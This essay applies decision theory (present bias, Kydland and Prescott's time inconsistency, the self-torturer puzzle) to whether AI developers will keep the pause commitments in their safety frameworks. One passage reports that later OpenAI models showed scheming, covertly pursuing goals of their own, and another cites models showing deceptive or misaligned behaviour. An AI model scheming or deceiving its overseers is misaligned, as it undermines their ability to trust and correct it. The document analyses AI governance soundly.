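# Dynamic inconsistency in stage-by-stage decisions to continue AI scaling

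## Deciding at each capability threshold whether to continue

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it adopts the plan that looks best to it and then predictably departs from it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who means to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first. The companies that train the most capable AI models may be another example. Since 2023, many of them have published plans for what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and some of those plans include stopping. A company writes its plan early, when the danger is still some way off. It decides later, one level of capability at a time, whether to follow the plan, when it has a new model and its rivals are close to catching up.

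### Scaling, thresholds and if-then commitments

Developers make progress largely by scaling, which means training successively more capable models, mainly with more computing power, data and research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that extra computing power in the initial training still improves models, and that a growing share of the improvement comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards. This process has no built-in stopping point, so each new model requires a new decision about whether to continue. A developer that makes each decision according to its current preferences and evidence is making stage-by-stage choices.

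A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets rules in advance for deciding whether to continue scaling. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, calls the core idea "evaluation-gated scaling". Under this approach, the developer defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which continuing without stronger safeguards would be too risky. It also commits to putting those safeguards in place when a model reaches a threshold, or to holding off further scaling and release if the safeguards look insufficient. Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own.

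By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept, compares them. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development itself. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote completely in February 2026. Most of these commitments are voluntary. Anthropic (2026) describes its own policy as "a voluntary framework", and although California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, developers set their own thresholds.

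The rules in a framework are mostly if-then commitments. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development until they are. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) works through a detailed example for the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

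The ideal experiment to test whether a model can do this would tell determined novices to build the weapon, give them basic equipment and the model, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that pose the same difficulties using a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Mostly they run much cheaper tests, such as questions about biology, which are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the real task, but passing them proves little. As models improve and begin to pass, the tests can no longer rule out the dangerous capability. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

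If the tests do suggest that, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract weapons advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. The developer can continue if it meets both conditions, but otherwise it should not release or store such a model until it can meet them. Karnofsky adds that this likely means pausing development once there are warning signs. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices make weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. At this stage, frameworks commonly call for an analysis of the remaining risk or for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that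 a model is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Whether the plan will hold depends partly on why people agree to it. Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments partly as a compromise. They give real safeguards to those who expect the dangerous capability soon, while those who doubt it will ever come expect to do little more than testing. This is a sensible way to get agreement, but it means that some of the people who agree do so because they expect never to have to adopt the safeguards.

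The other is that deciding whether a threshold has been reached takes judgement. Pistillo collects complaints that developers define their thresholds loosely. Observers could reasonably disagree, for instance, about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in OpenAI's first framework. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models. A document dated one day earlier gave Anthropic's view, which the company called uncertain, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both can be true, as Zinner notes, but it follows that the developer decides when it has reached a threshold as well as what to do then.

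### The decision tree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the classic problem of this kind as a decision tree for Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail home. He can have the crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained and choose, once he hears the song, between sailing on and staying on the island for good. He would most like to sail unrestrained and then sail on, but he knows that he would stay.

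The developer's decision tree has the same shape. The developer first adopts either a binding policy or a revisable one, both of which prescribe a pause if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If that happens, a developer with a binding policy pauses, because it has already given up the decision, perhaps to a regulator, while a developer with a revisable policy must still choose whether to pause or continue.

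Some invented numbers make the conflict visible:

| Path | Value as the developer sees it today | Value as it sees it at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Revisable policy, then pause | 10 | 4 |
| Binding policy, so pause | 7 | no choice left |
| Revisable policy, then continue | 2 | 6 |

The binding policy scores below a voluntary pause because the developer would have to stop even if the threshold turned out to be set in the wrong place.

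A naive developer assumes it can follow any path. It adopts the revisable policy because it expects to pause at the threshold, an outcome it values today at 10. When it reaches the threshold, it values pausing at 4 and continuing at 6, so it continues and ends up with the outcome it values today at 2.

A sophisticated developer reasons backwards: it predicts that it will prefer to continue at the threshold, concludes that the revisable policy is really worth 2, and chooses the binding policy, which is worth 7. This is precommitment, which means acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive. Precommitment can be weaker than being tied to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a saver who joins a payroll scheme with a penalty for withdrawals, or who promises a friend to put the money aside. A published framework is closer to the promise, because the developer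 can still continue but would find it embarrassing. If no stronger commitment is available, a sophisticated developer can still plan around the choice it expects to make, for instance by building the safeguards so early that the hard choice never comes up.

A resolute developer adopts the revisable policy, then pauses because that was its plan, and gets the 10. Many decision theorists find this puzzling, because it is unclear what it would mean for the developer to choose the pause if it prefers, all things considered, to continue. And if it cares about keeping its word, the 4 should already include that concern and would therefore be larger.

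A developer can also make no plan. When Anthropic (2026) clarified its RSP in April 2026, it wrote that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it. Such a freedom lets a developer pause at the threshold but leaves open whether it will, so there is no plan to depart from.

Dynamic inconsistency now has a precise meaning. Let *n* be the situation at the threshold, described in full: what the tests found, which safeguards are ready, what rivals are doing. Write $V_0$ for the developer's valuation today and $V_1$ for its valuation on arrival. The developer is dynamically inconsistent if

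$V_0(\text{pause} \mid n) > V_0(\text{continue} \mid n)$ but $V_1(\text{continue} \mid n) > V_1(\text{pause} \mid n)$,

and it could have predicted this today. In the table, 10 beats 2 and then 6 beats 4. (An excessive weight on whatever is near in time is one thing that could produce such a flip.) Most of the work in this definition falls on *n* being the same on both sides. If the developer arrives somewhere other than the situation it planned for, a change of course is no evidence of inconsistency.

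### Learning, rivalry and insincerity

Suppose a developer plans to pause if a model passes a certain test, because it believes that passing means a one-in-five chance of serious harm without new safeguards. Before the model is finished, a better experiment puts the chance at one in ten thousand, so the developer continues. This breaks the framework as written, but it isn't a mistake. The developer has learned something if the people who wrote the plan would have chosen to continue given the new evidence, and has changed its preferences if they would still have chosen to pause.

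Learning is also the main reason to hesitate over binding rules. I. J. Good proved in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. A rule that fixes the decision early gives up the value of that evidence. But the proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, and the argument for staying flexible also assumes that its values don't change. A developer that badly wants to continue may give reassuring evidence too much weight.

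Developers learn some things that no plan could have provided for. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest model. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's later models showed a dangerous capability the framework did not cover, which was scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own. Developers cannot write an if-then commitment about a danger they have not thought of, so revising a framework to include it does not break an earlier commitment.

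Rivalry is a different problem because it changes what a pause achieves. The 10 in the table may depend on other developers pausing too. If they do not, one of them will build the dangerous model anyway, and pausing alone might be worth only 1, even as the developer judges it today. A developer that thinks so should include an escape clause in its commitment, which usually lets the commitment lapse if rivals have not made the same one. If it then continues because its rivals did, it is following its plan. Rivalry also needs a different remedy, since one company's precommitment does not restrain the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for example, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities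 advance without necessarily stopping.

Competition is a poor excuse for breaking a promise to pause, because every developer that wrote a framework knew it had competitors. A developer that promised an unconditional pause and later cites competition either failed to account for its competitors when it made the promise, or was dynamically inconsistent, in that it expected to keep the promise despite them and then did not.

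A developer that never meant to pause, and promised to do so to please regulators or recruits, does not depart from its plan when it continues. At the threshold it looks exactly like a sincere developer that gave way. Any difference is more likely to show earlier, in how much each spent on preparing. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level of safeguards in time. A company that planned to ignore its own rule would have had less reason to do that, although good security has other benefits.

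The comparison with Ulysses also fits companies less well, because he is one man and a company is many people. The staff who draft a framework may be sincere but have little say when the company reaches the threshold. A company can therefore appear to reverse its preferences when different people are making the decision.

### The ratchet

A ratchet is one-way drift in which each loosened standard becomes the baseline for the next decision. Suppose a developer's reviewers accept any revision that allows at most 10% more risk than the current framework does. After eight revisions that each add the full 10%, the developer tolerates more than twice the original risk (1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.14), even though the reviewers applied the same rule each time and their preferences never reversed.

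The ratchet is a separate claim from dynamic inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that stable preferences can still lead someone astray over a series of choices, if the person prefers each step to the one before it but ranks the last step below the first. Inconsistency also doesn't imply a ratchet, since a developer might abandon one pause under pressure, regret it, and tighten its rules.

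A fixed reference point helps counter a ratchet. A post on the forum LessWrong, *retroactive if then commitments*, takes this to an extreme by arguing that companies should behave as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Its example is an imagined 2020 commitment to pause once AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post notes that models have since done this and concludes that the companies should pause. The obvious objection is that nobody made that commitment in 2020, and that people then knew much less about what such behaviour would look like or how much harm it would do. Still, a model that looks routine against last year's baseline can look alarming against one from 2020.

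It is not obvious at a glance whether real frameworks have ratcheted. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its RSP since 2023, and some changes made it stricter. The company added a threshold for weapons development in March 2025, and in April 2026 it gave its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, new powers over external review.

### Where the positions divide

People disagree about whether revisions in stage-by-stage scaling go mostly in one direction, what causes them, and whether a binding rule set in advance would do better.

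Anyone can begin to check whether a developer's commitments have weakened by comparing successive versions of its policy, although someone has to judge how much a new reporting duty weighs against a weaker promise to pause. The reason for a change is harder to establish, because temptation, learning, competition and insincerity can all produce the same edit. Even a clear pattern of loosening would not identify the cause, because developers who had set their early thresholds too cautiously would also loosen them repeatedly as they learned more.

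Whether a binding rule is worthwhile depends heavily on why a developer departs from its earlier plan. A rule helps a developer that would otherwise give in to temptation, but hurts one that would have used new evidence well. If the cause is competition, the rule has to cover rivals too. Someone who finds no departure from the plan could still want a binding rule, because a framework whose safeguards were ready at each threshold has never had to make a developer pause.

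## The case that a developer will not carry out its own plan to pause

Economists have two explanations for why a planner would abandon a plan that it made sincerely and with good information. One is present bias, which means giving extra weight to the present. The other applies even to an unbiased planner. Some promises bring their benefits before they have to be kept, and a planner that has already received the benefit may have nothing left to gain from keeping its word. Both explanations suggest that an AI developer should give up the option to continue while the capability threshold is still some way off.

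### Present bias

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans the best way to spend a fixed sum over the coming years but remains free to reconsider. Strotz found that the person will generally not follow the plan, even if everything turns out as they expected. The reason is the way people discount, or value things less because they lie in the future. If someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, the date matters as much to them in June as in August. But if they care about the champagne more as it gets closer, their priorities change over time, and their plan may change too.

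If a person discounts future value by how far away it is in time, their plans stay stable only if the rate is constant, meaning that each further year of delay cuts the value by the same proportion. A person who discounts this way in 1956 weighs 1957 against 1958 exactly as they will in 1957, so they have no reason to change the plan when 1957 arrives.

People often don't discount this way. Someone might take $10 now over $12 tomorrow, yet prefer $12 in a year and a day to $10 in a year. The beta-delta model is a simple way to write this down. It comes from Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used it to explain how people save. If $u_t$ is the benefit (or cost, if negative) that arrives in period $t$, then the value of a plan, as the planner sees it in period $t$, is

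$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots)$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor, which applies again for each period of delay, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that applies once to everything in the future. With the values Laibson plots, $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.99$, everything in the future loses 40% of its value immediately and then only 1% more per period.

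Now take an invented developer with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. Pausing would cost it 6 at the threshold, mostly in lost sales, and bring 10 later, because its models would be safer. Seen in advance, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so the developer halves both:

$0.5 \times (10 - 6) = +2$

It plans to pause. At the threshold the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still in the future:

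$-6 + 0.5 \times 10 = -1$

Continuing is worth 0, so it continues. It has learned nothing new about the model, and the pause costs exactly what it expected.

With $\delta = 1$, a developer plans to pause whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, but it only goes through with the pause if the cost is below $\beta$ times the benefit. In this example, it would carry out a pause that costs less than 5, but would plan and then abandon one that costs between 5 and 10. A developer's acceptance of several short delays therefore doesn't show that it would accept a long one.

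Impatience alone does not make a developer abandon a plan to pause. If $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the developer halves the value of everything for each period of delay. Pausing is then worth $-6 + 5 = -1$ at the threshold and $-3 + 2.5 = -0.5$ one period earlier. This developer cares very little about the future, but it is consistent because it never planned to pause.

A present-biased developer can also keep sincerely intending to pause. If another threshold lies ahead with the same costs and benefits, a naive developer compares pausing now, worth −1, with pausing next time, worth +2. It postpones the pause, then makes the same comparison at the next threshold. Strotz saw this pattern in sentences that begin "I resolve, starting next" and in the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough from the day they enlist, which attracts people who want to be in the army but not yet.

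Part of the appeal of safety frameworks was that the strictest conditions applied only later. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that this makes it easier to get people to commit now. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who was involved in drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that labs and governments are "much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than realized present value". This is a good reason to ask for the promise early, but also a reason to doubt that a developer will keep it, since by then the developer would be sacrificing present value. Still, this doesn't prove that developers are present-biased, since some may have agreed because they expected never to have to keep the promise.

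### Promises that pay in advance

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a planner can abandon its best plan even though its preferences never change. Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but if people do build, it is best to protect the houses with dams and levees. A government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people can see that it will want to once enough houses are standing, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Only a law against building there would have kept them away.

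Kydland and Prescott found dynamic inconsistency even in a society of identical households. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because the problem arose without a greedy despot or conflicting goals.

A developer could face the same problem with a published framework. Suppose that announcing a rule to pause earns it 5 before the threshold, in trust, recruits and lighter regulation, and that pausing then costs 3. The total depends on what the developer does and on whether its audience believed the announcement:

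| | Developer pauses | Developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Audience believed it would pause | 2 | 5 |
| Audience expected it to continue | −3 | 0 |

In both rows, the developer gets 3 more by continuing than by pausing. By the time it chooses, it has either received the 5 from its announcement or it hasn't, and pausing can't change that. If the audience works this out beforehand, the announcement brings no benefit and the developer ends up with 0. It could have had 2 if the audience had been able to rely on the pause.

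This developer doesn't meet the formal test for dynamic inconsistency, in which $V_0$ favours pausing and $V_1$ favours continuing in the same situation. If asked on the first day what it would prefer once it had the 5, it would have said continuing. But its decision can affect more on the first day, when it is still choosing a rule and a pause that people can count on would gain it the 5 and lose it the 3. By the threshold it already has the 5, so pausing would only lose it the 3. The developer still fits the ordinary description of dynamic inconsistency, since it predictably abandons its best plan.

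Kydland and Prescott prove the point with two periods. Let $S$ be what the planner wants to maximise, $\pi_2$ its decision in the second period, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ what everyone else does in each period. People's early behaviour, $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, depends partly on the decision they expect later, and $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A planner that waits until the second period to decide takes $x_1$ as given and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

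$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$

The best plan has to satisfy a different condition, with an extra term:

$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0$

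The extra term measures how much the expected decision changes people's earlier behaviour, and how much that behaviour matters to the developer. It is zero if expecting a pause doesn't change what anyone does, or if the change doesn't benefit the developer. Otherwise, a developer that waits until each stage to decide whether to pause will generally do worse than one that follows the best plan.

People do seem to have given developers credit in advance. Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that early policies like Anthropic's already reduced risk, partly by making a pause more likely if protective measures weren't ready in time. Christiano also wrote that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. Hubinger called voluntary commitments one of the most effective ways to shape regulation, which suggests developers could hope to gain from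 making them. Neither writer said how large the gain was.

If customers and investors expect a developer never to pause, they will build businesses and sign contracts that depend on its next model, just as people build houses on the flood plain. These commitments also make a pause more expensive when the developer reaches the threshold, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

The announcement earns nothing only if the audience is sure the developer will continue. If the audience gives the pause a probability $p$, the announcement earns $5p$, and an unbound developer can collect that and then continue. Binding itself earns the developer 2, so it is better off unbound whenever $p$ is above 0.4. A more trusting audience therefore gives it less reason to bind itself. Some of the audience was wary from the start. When companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 not to develop models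 they couldn't make safe, ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* asked in its headline whether they would stick to it.

The example also assumes that nobody can take back the 5, but employees can resign and regulators can tighten the rules. If continuing would lose the developer trust worth more than 3, it would pause without any binding rule. A developer that expects to need the same people's trust at the next threshold has more reason to worry about losing it than one that doesn't.

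### Working backwards from the threshold

An obvious objection to any binding rule is that it adds nothing, because a developer that is free to choose can pause if pausing turns out to be right. Fischer (1988) recalls that the same objection weakened the case for fixed rules in monetary policy until 1977, since a central bank could always adopt a desirable policy at its own discretion.

The reply uses backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then using the answer to make the one before. In the present-bias example, a sophisticated developer foresees that at the threshold it will value pausing at −1 and continuing at 0, so without a binding rule it will continue and get 0. It should be willing to give up anything up to 2 in payoff today for a rule that makes it pause.

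When there are several thresholds ahead, a developer that foresees its own choices also can't expect to pause at a later one. It knows that it won't pause at the last threshold. At the one before, it therefore can't count on pausing later, so it compares −1 for pausing with 0 for continuing, and continues. The same reasoning applies at each earlier threshold, back to the first. The developer predicts its own behavior correctly and still never pauses.

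If such a planner cannot bind itself, it can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, in which it rejects every plan that it won't carry out and picks the best of the rest. Suppose the developer could slow down instead of pausing, at a cost of 2 and for a later benefit of 5. In advance, slowing down is worth $0.5 \times (5 - 2) = +1.5$, which is less than the pause is worth. At the threshold it is worth $-2 + 2.5 = +0.5$, so the developer will do it. A developer that replaces a promise to pause with a more modest one may therefore have become more realistic about what it will do, and the new promise may achieve more than the old one would have.

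The same reasoning applies to the announcement, which is worth 2 with a binding rule. Without one, it is worth nothing if the audience also reasons backwards. Kydland and Prescott stress that they are not accusing policymakers of being stupid, evil or even shortsighted. A planner can consider the whole future at every step and still do worse than one that follows a rule, because by the time it chooses, it can no longer influence what people did in expectation of its choice.

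### Taking away the option to continue

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a commitment credible if others believe that whoever makes it will follow through. A present-biased developer could bind itself in secret, so it needs others to believe its commitment only if it also wants to be rewarded for making it.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, collects examples of people constraining their own later behaviour. Someone who knows they will want to stay up for the late film asks for a hotel room without a television, and Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Others put the alarm clock across the room. The philosopher Georg Lukács told a visitor that he had written so much because he had been under house arrest.

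*Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), groups these devices by what they do to the option. A person can remove it, attach a penalty to it, make it available only after a delay, or avoid finding out that it exists. A developer can hardly avoid knowing that it could train a larger model, but the other devices all have some equivalent for a developer.

Removing the option means letting somebody else decide, as when a government hands interest rates to an independent central bank. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives a mathematical reason to prefer removing options to adding incentives. It models a present-biased planner that has to get through a network of tasks to earn a reward. Letting the planner spend in advance on extra rewards for its later self helps in some networks, but in others the reward it needs remains exponentially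 large. Deleting some of its later options is a powerful remedy, and an ordinary deadline does this by removing the option of doing the task afterwards.

A developer can make continuing costly by attaching a penalty to it. In the present-bias example, a fine of just over 1 would be enough if the developer had to pay it immediately. A later fine would have to be more than 2, because the developer halves everything in the future. For the developer that has already banked its 5, the fine would have to exceed 3. Such a fine is hard to create by private contract. Laibson explains that US courts generally compensate people for losses but refuse to enforce a penalty that is there only to deter a breach, so an outside body that loses nothing when the developer continues could not collect. The other side may also agree to waive the fine when the developer asks, and if everyone foresees this, the contract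 will not deter the developer.

Delay is the mildest commitment device, and it works well against present bias. Laibson's savers can put money in an asset that takes one period to sell, so they can't spend it on impulse. Suppose that changes to a developer's framework likewise take effect one period after the developer decides on them. To continue scaling at the threshold, the developer would have to cancel the pause one period earlier, when the pause still looks worth +2, so it keeps the rule. Kydland and Prescott similarly recommend economic policy rules that are simple enough for everyone to notice a deviation, and suggest that Congress could legislate them with a two-year delay before they take effect. A developer's delay would have to be longer than the time between seeing a threshold coming and reaching it, which may be short.

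Safety frameworks contain few firm commitments to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a policy to put development on hold when safeguards fall short. Four got 50%, the highest score any company received, and the other eight got 25% or less. Meta, one of the four, clearly committed to stop, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so the commitment might not apply once another model can do the same thing. xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". A company could still get out of a firmly worded commitment because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, companies revise these commitments unilaterally.

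*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. It distinguishes costly signals, which show what a country wants or change its incentives, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible. A developer's published framework is at best a costly signal in this sense.

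Some people at the companies seem to want outside help with slowing down. In July 2026, company staff signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option to slow down at some point, and third-party support when they did. Such support would make pausing easier without making it harder to continue. It could be enough to make the present-biased developer pause, if it brings the cost of pausing below 5. The developer that has already secured its 5 would still continue as long as pausing had any cost.

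Starting a pause also doesn't guarantee that it will last. According to a reply published with Hubinger's essay, a company that pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure to lift the pause as it faced not to begin it. The drawbacks of each month of a pause are immediate and the benefits come later, so a present-biased developer could start a pause and then end it early. A commitment device therefore has to cover the decision to resume as well as the decision to pause.

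### A company is many people

Strotz wrote that the decision-maker "may be a firm or an individual", but the people who draft a company's plan may not be the ones who later decide whether to follow it.

The same mathematics can describe a succession of decision-makers or a single person. Strotz imagines a family of brothers in which the eldest decides how to divide the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The brothers all care about one another, but each weighs the family's interests differently, so the family's plans keep changing even though no brother changes his mind. The head of the family may well want to put the money in an irrevocable trust while he can. Laibson credits Phelps and Pollak with a model of altruism between generations, which also involves separate people. He then applied their formula to one person, treating the saver as a series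 of selves who play a game against each other.

A company whose managers and investors come and go can therefore behave like a present-biased person. This happens whenever the people in charge at each stage care more about their own period than their predecessors did when planning for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which companies sincerely intend to put safety first but shareholders press them to cut corners.

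Elster once saw constitutions as a form of precommitment in which a society binds itself, but he came to doubt this after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks Seip's claim is too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. Cautious staff might likewise use a safety framework to bind their commercial colleagues, or whoever runs the company in five years. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what takes the place of Ulysses's ropes when a political community binds itself, and why powerful people would keep obeying rules that conflict with their immediate interests. A company faces the same problem, because the people who want to continue scaling may also be able to rewrite the framework.

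It is also less clear whose side an outsider should take. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which the sailors hold Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, although he begs them to stop. Nobody doubts that the sailors were right, but Schelling warns that people who think about such cases are not impartial. We side with the person who set the alarm clock over the one who wants to stay in bed, and Schelling admits, "I write only when I am awake." The people who write safety frameworks are in a similar position, because they write before the threshold is reached, when pausing doesn't yet require them to give anything up. Strotz doubted that there was any neutral way to choose between a person's earlier and later selves. He suggested trusting people's plans for the years that begin a little way ahead, because nothing in that part of the plan is close enough to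 tempt them. That would favour the early framework, at least where the later decision-makers have no new information.

The most direct objection to the argument from present bias is that Laibson relies on experiments with animals and individual people, while a company has budgets, committees and a finance department. If a company discounts every project at one annual rate, it meets Strotz's condition for consistent planning. Strotz also thought that most people learn to plan consistently through upbringing and social pressure, and company procedures might well have the same effect. Managers may still be individually impatient, but showing that their impatience affects the company's decisions would require evidence about companies.

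Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on that evidence. Even a perfectly patient developer with unchanging goals would continue scaling once it had received the 5, provided that pausing would leave it worse off and nobody could take the 5 back. But the argument applies only if people rewarded the promise before the developer had to keep it. If a developer told no one about its plan, the plan would have earned it no trust, and only something like present bias could explain why it predictably failed to pause.

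## The case that acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result

A developer that approves each stage because it adds little to the one before can reach a result it would never have chosen. This can happen even if the developer breaks no promise and gives no extra weight to the present. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives the standard philosophical example, in which a man reaches agony in steps too small to feel.

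### The self-torturer

Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* describes a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he can leave the dial alone or turn it up by one, and each turn earns him $10,000. He can never turn it back down. Each week he can try out the settings before he decides, so he knows how bad the high ones are.

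At setting 0 he reasons that setting 1 will feel the same and leave him $10,000 richer, so he turns the dial. The same reasoning applies at every later setting. If he follows it to the end, he will have $10 million but be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. His preferences don't change along the way, and he knows what each turn will do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes his preferences as a loop, where "<" means "is worse than":

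setting 0 < setting 1 < ... < setting 999 < setting 1000 < setting 0

Preferences that loop like this are intransitive, so nobody can rank the options from best to worst. Nearly everyone agrees that the man should stop somewhere, but philosophers disagree about why.

### Where the mistake lies

Quinn accepted that the man's preferences form a loop, and blamed the theory that tells him to follow them one pair of settings at a time. Many decision theorists would blame the preferences, because someone who has them is easy to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a computer owner who prefers type A to type B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades he has his original computer back and is three dollars poorer.

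The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou extended Quinn's diagnosis to pollution. Andreou argued that a single agent, or a community that agreed about everything, could still damage its own environment. One more month of producing some luxury makes no noticeable difference to anyone's health, but decades of production do noticeable harm. People usually explain such damage as a conflict of interests, in which each person gains from polluting and everyone else is harmed. If Andreou is right, a developer with no rivals and no internal disagreements could still keep scaling until it reached a result it thinks unacceptable.

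Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, trace the problem to vague goals. The self-torturer wants a life relatively free of pain, and no single turn of the dial decides whether he has one. Similarly, someone writing a book can read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon and still finish the book, but someone who always reads one more article will never finish. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. The self-torturer's goal requires him to stop at some acceptable point, and it permits him to refuse a turn even if that turn looks worthwhile by itself.

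They test this idea on a self-torturer with amnesia, who thinks his pain comes from an accident and expects no further offers. He also turns the dial all the way up, but he doesn't seem irrational, because each time he thinks he is making a single good trade. The ordinary self-torturer knows he is partway through a series. A company can resemble the amnesiac if each review team sees only the newest model and the one before it, even though somebody there remembers the whole series.

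One objection is that avoiding pain isn't a vague goal. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in it is graded, meaning that less pain is better at every level and there is no fuzzy boundary between success and failure. If so, every turn that hurts more makes the man worse off in that respect, and he has to weigh the added pain against $10,000.

The third diagnosis is that some of the steps are harmful after all. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue that Quinn was wrong to treat every step as harmless. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report the argument, the self-torturer gets a trial period in which she tries the settings in different orders and describes how each one feels. She might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. Some neighbouring settings must differ like this, since the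 first and last settings clearly do. She should treat the difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, models this with a self-torturer who gains money worth 5 with each turn, while her total pain grows by about a third. At setting 10, another turn would add 5.8 in pain, more than the money is worth, so she should stop. If she continues, by setting 16 she is worse off than when she started.

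Real preferences are less exact, so nobody can say which turn is the first bad one. Elson compares this to the puzzle of the heap. Removing enough grains from a heap of sand leaves something that isn't a heap, so it must be false that removing one grain never makes the difference, even though no one can name the grain that does. Likewise, it is false that the next turn is always worth taking. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in the unclear middle region, and no point there is clearly better than the others. Elson admits that this leaves Quinn's original version unsolved, because if the man truly can't feel a difference, it is hard to see why he should refuse $10,000.

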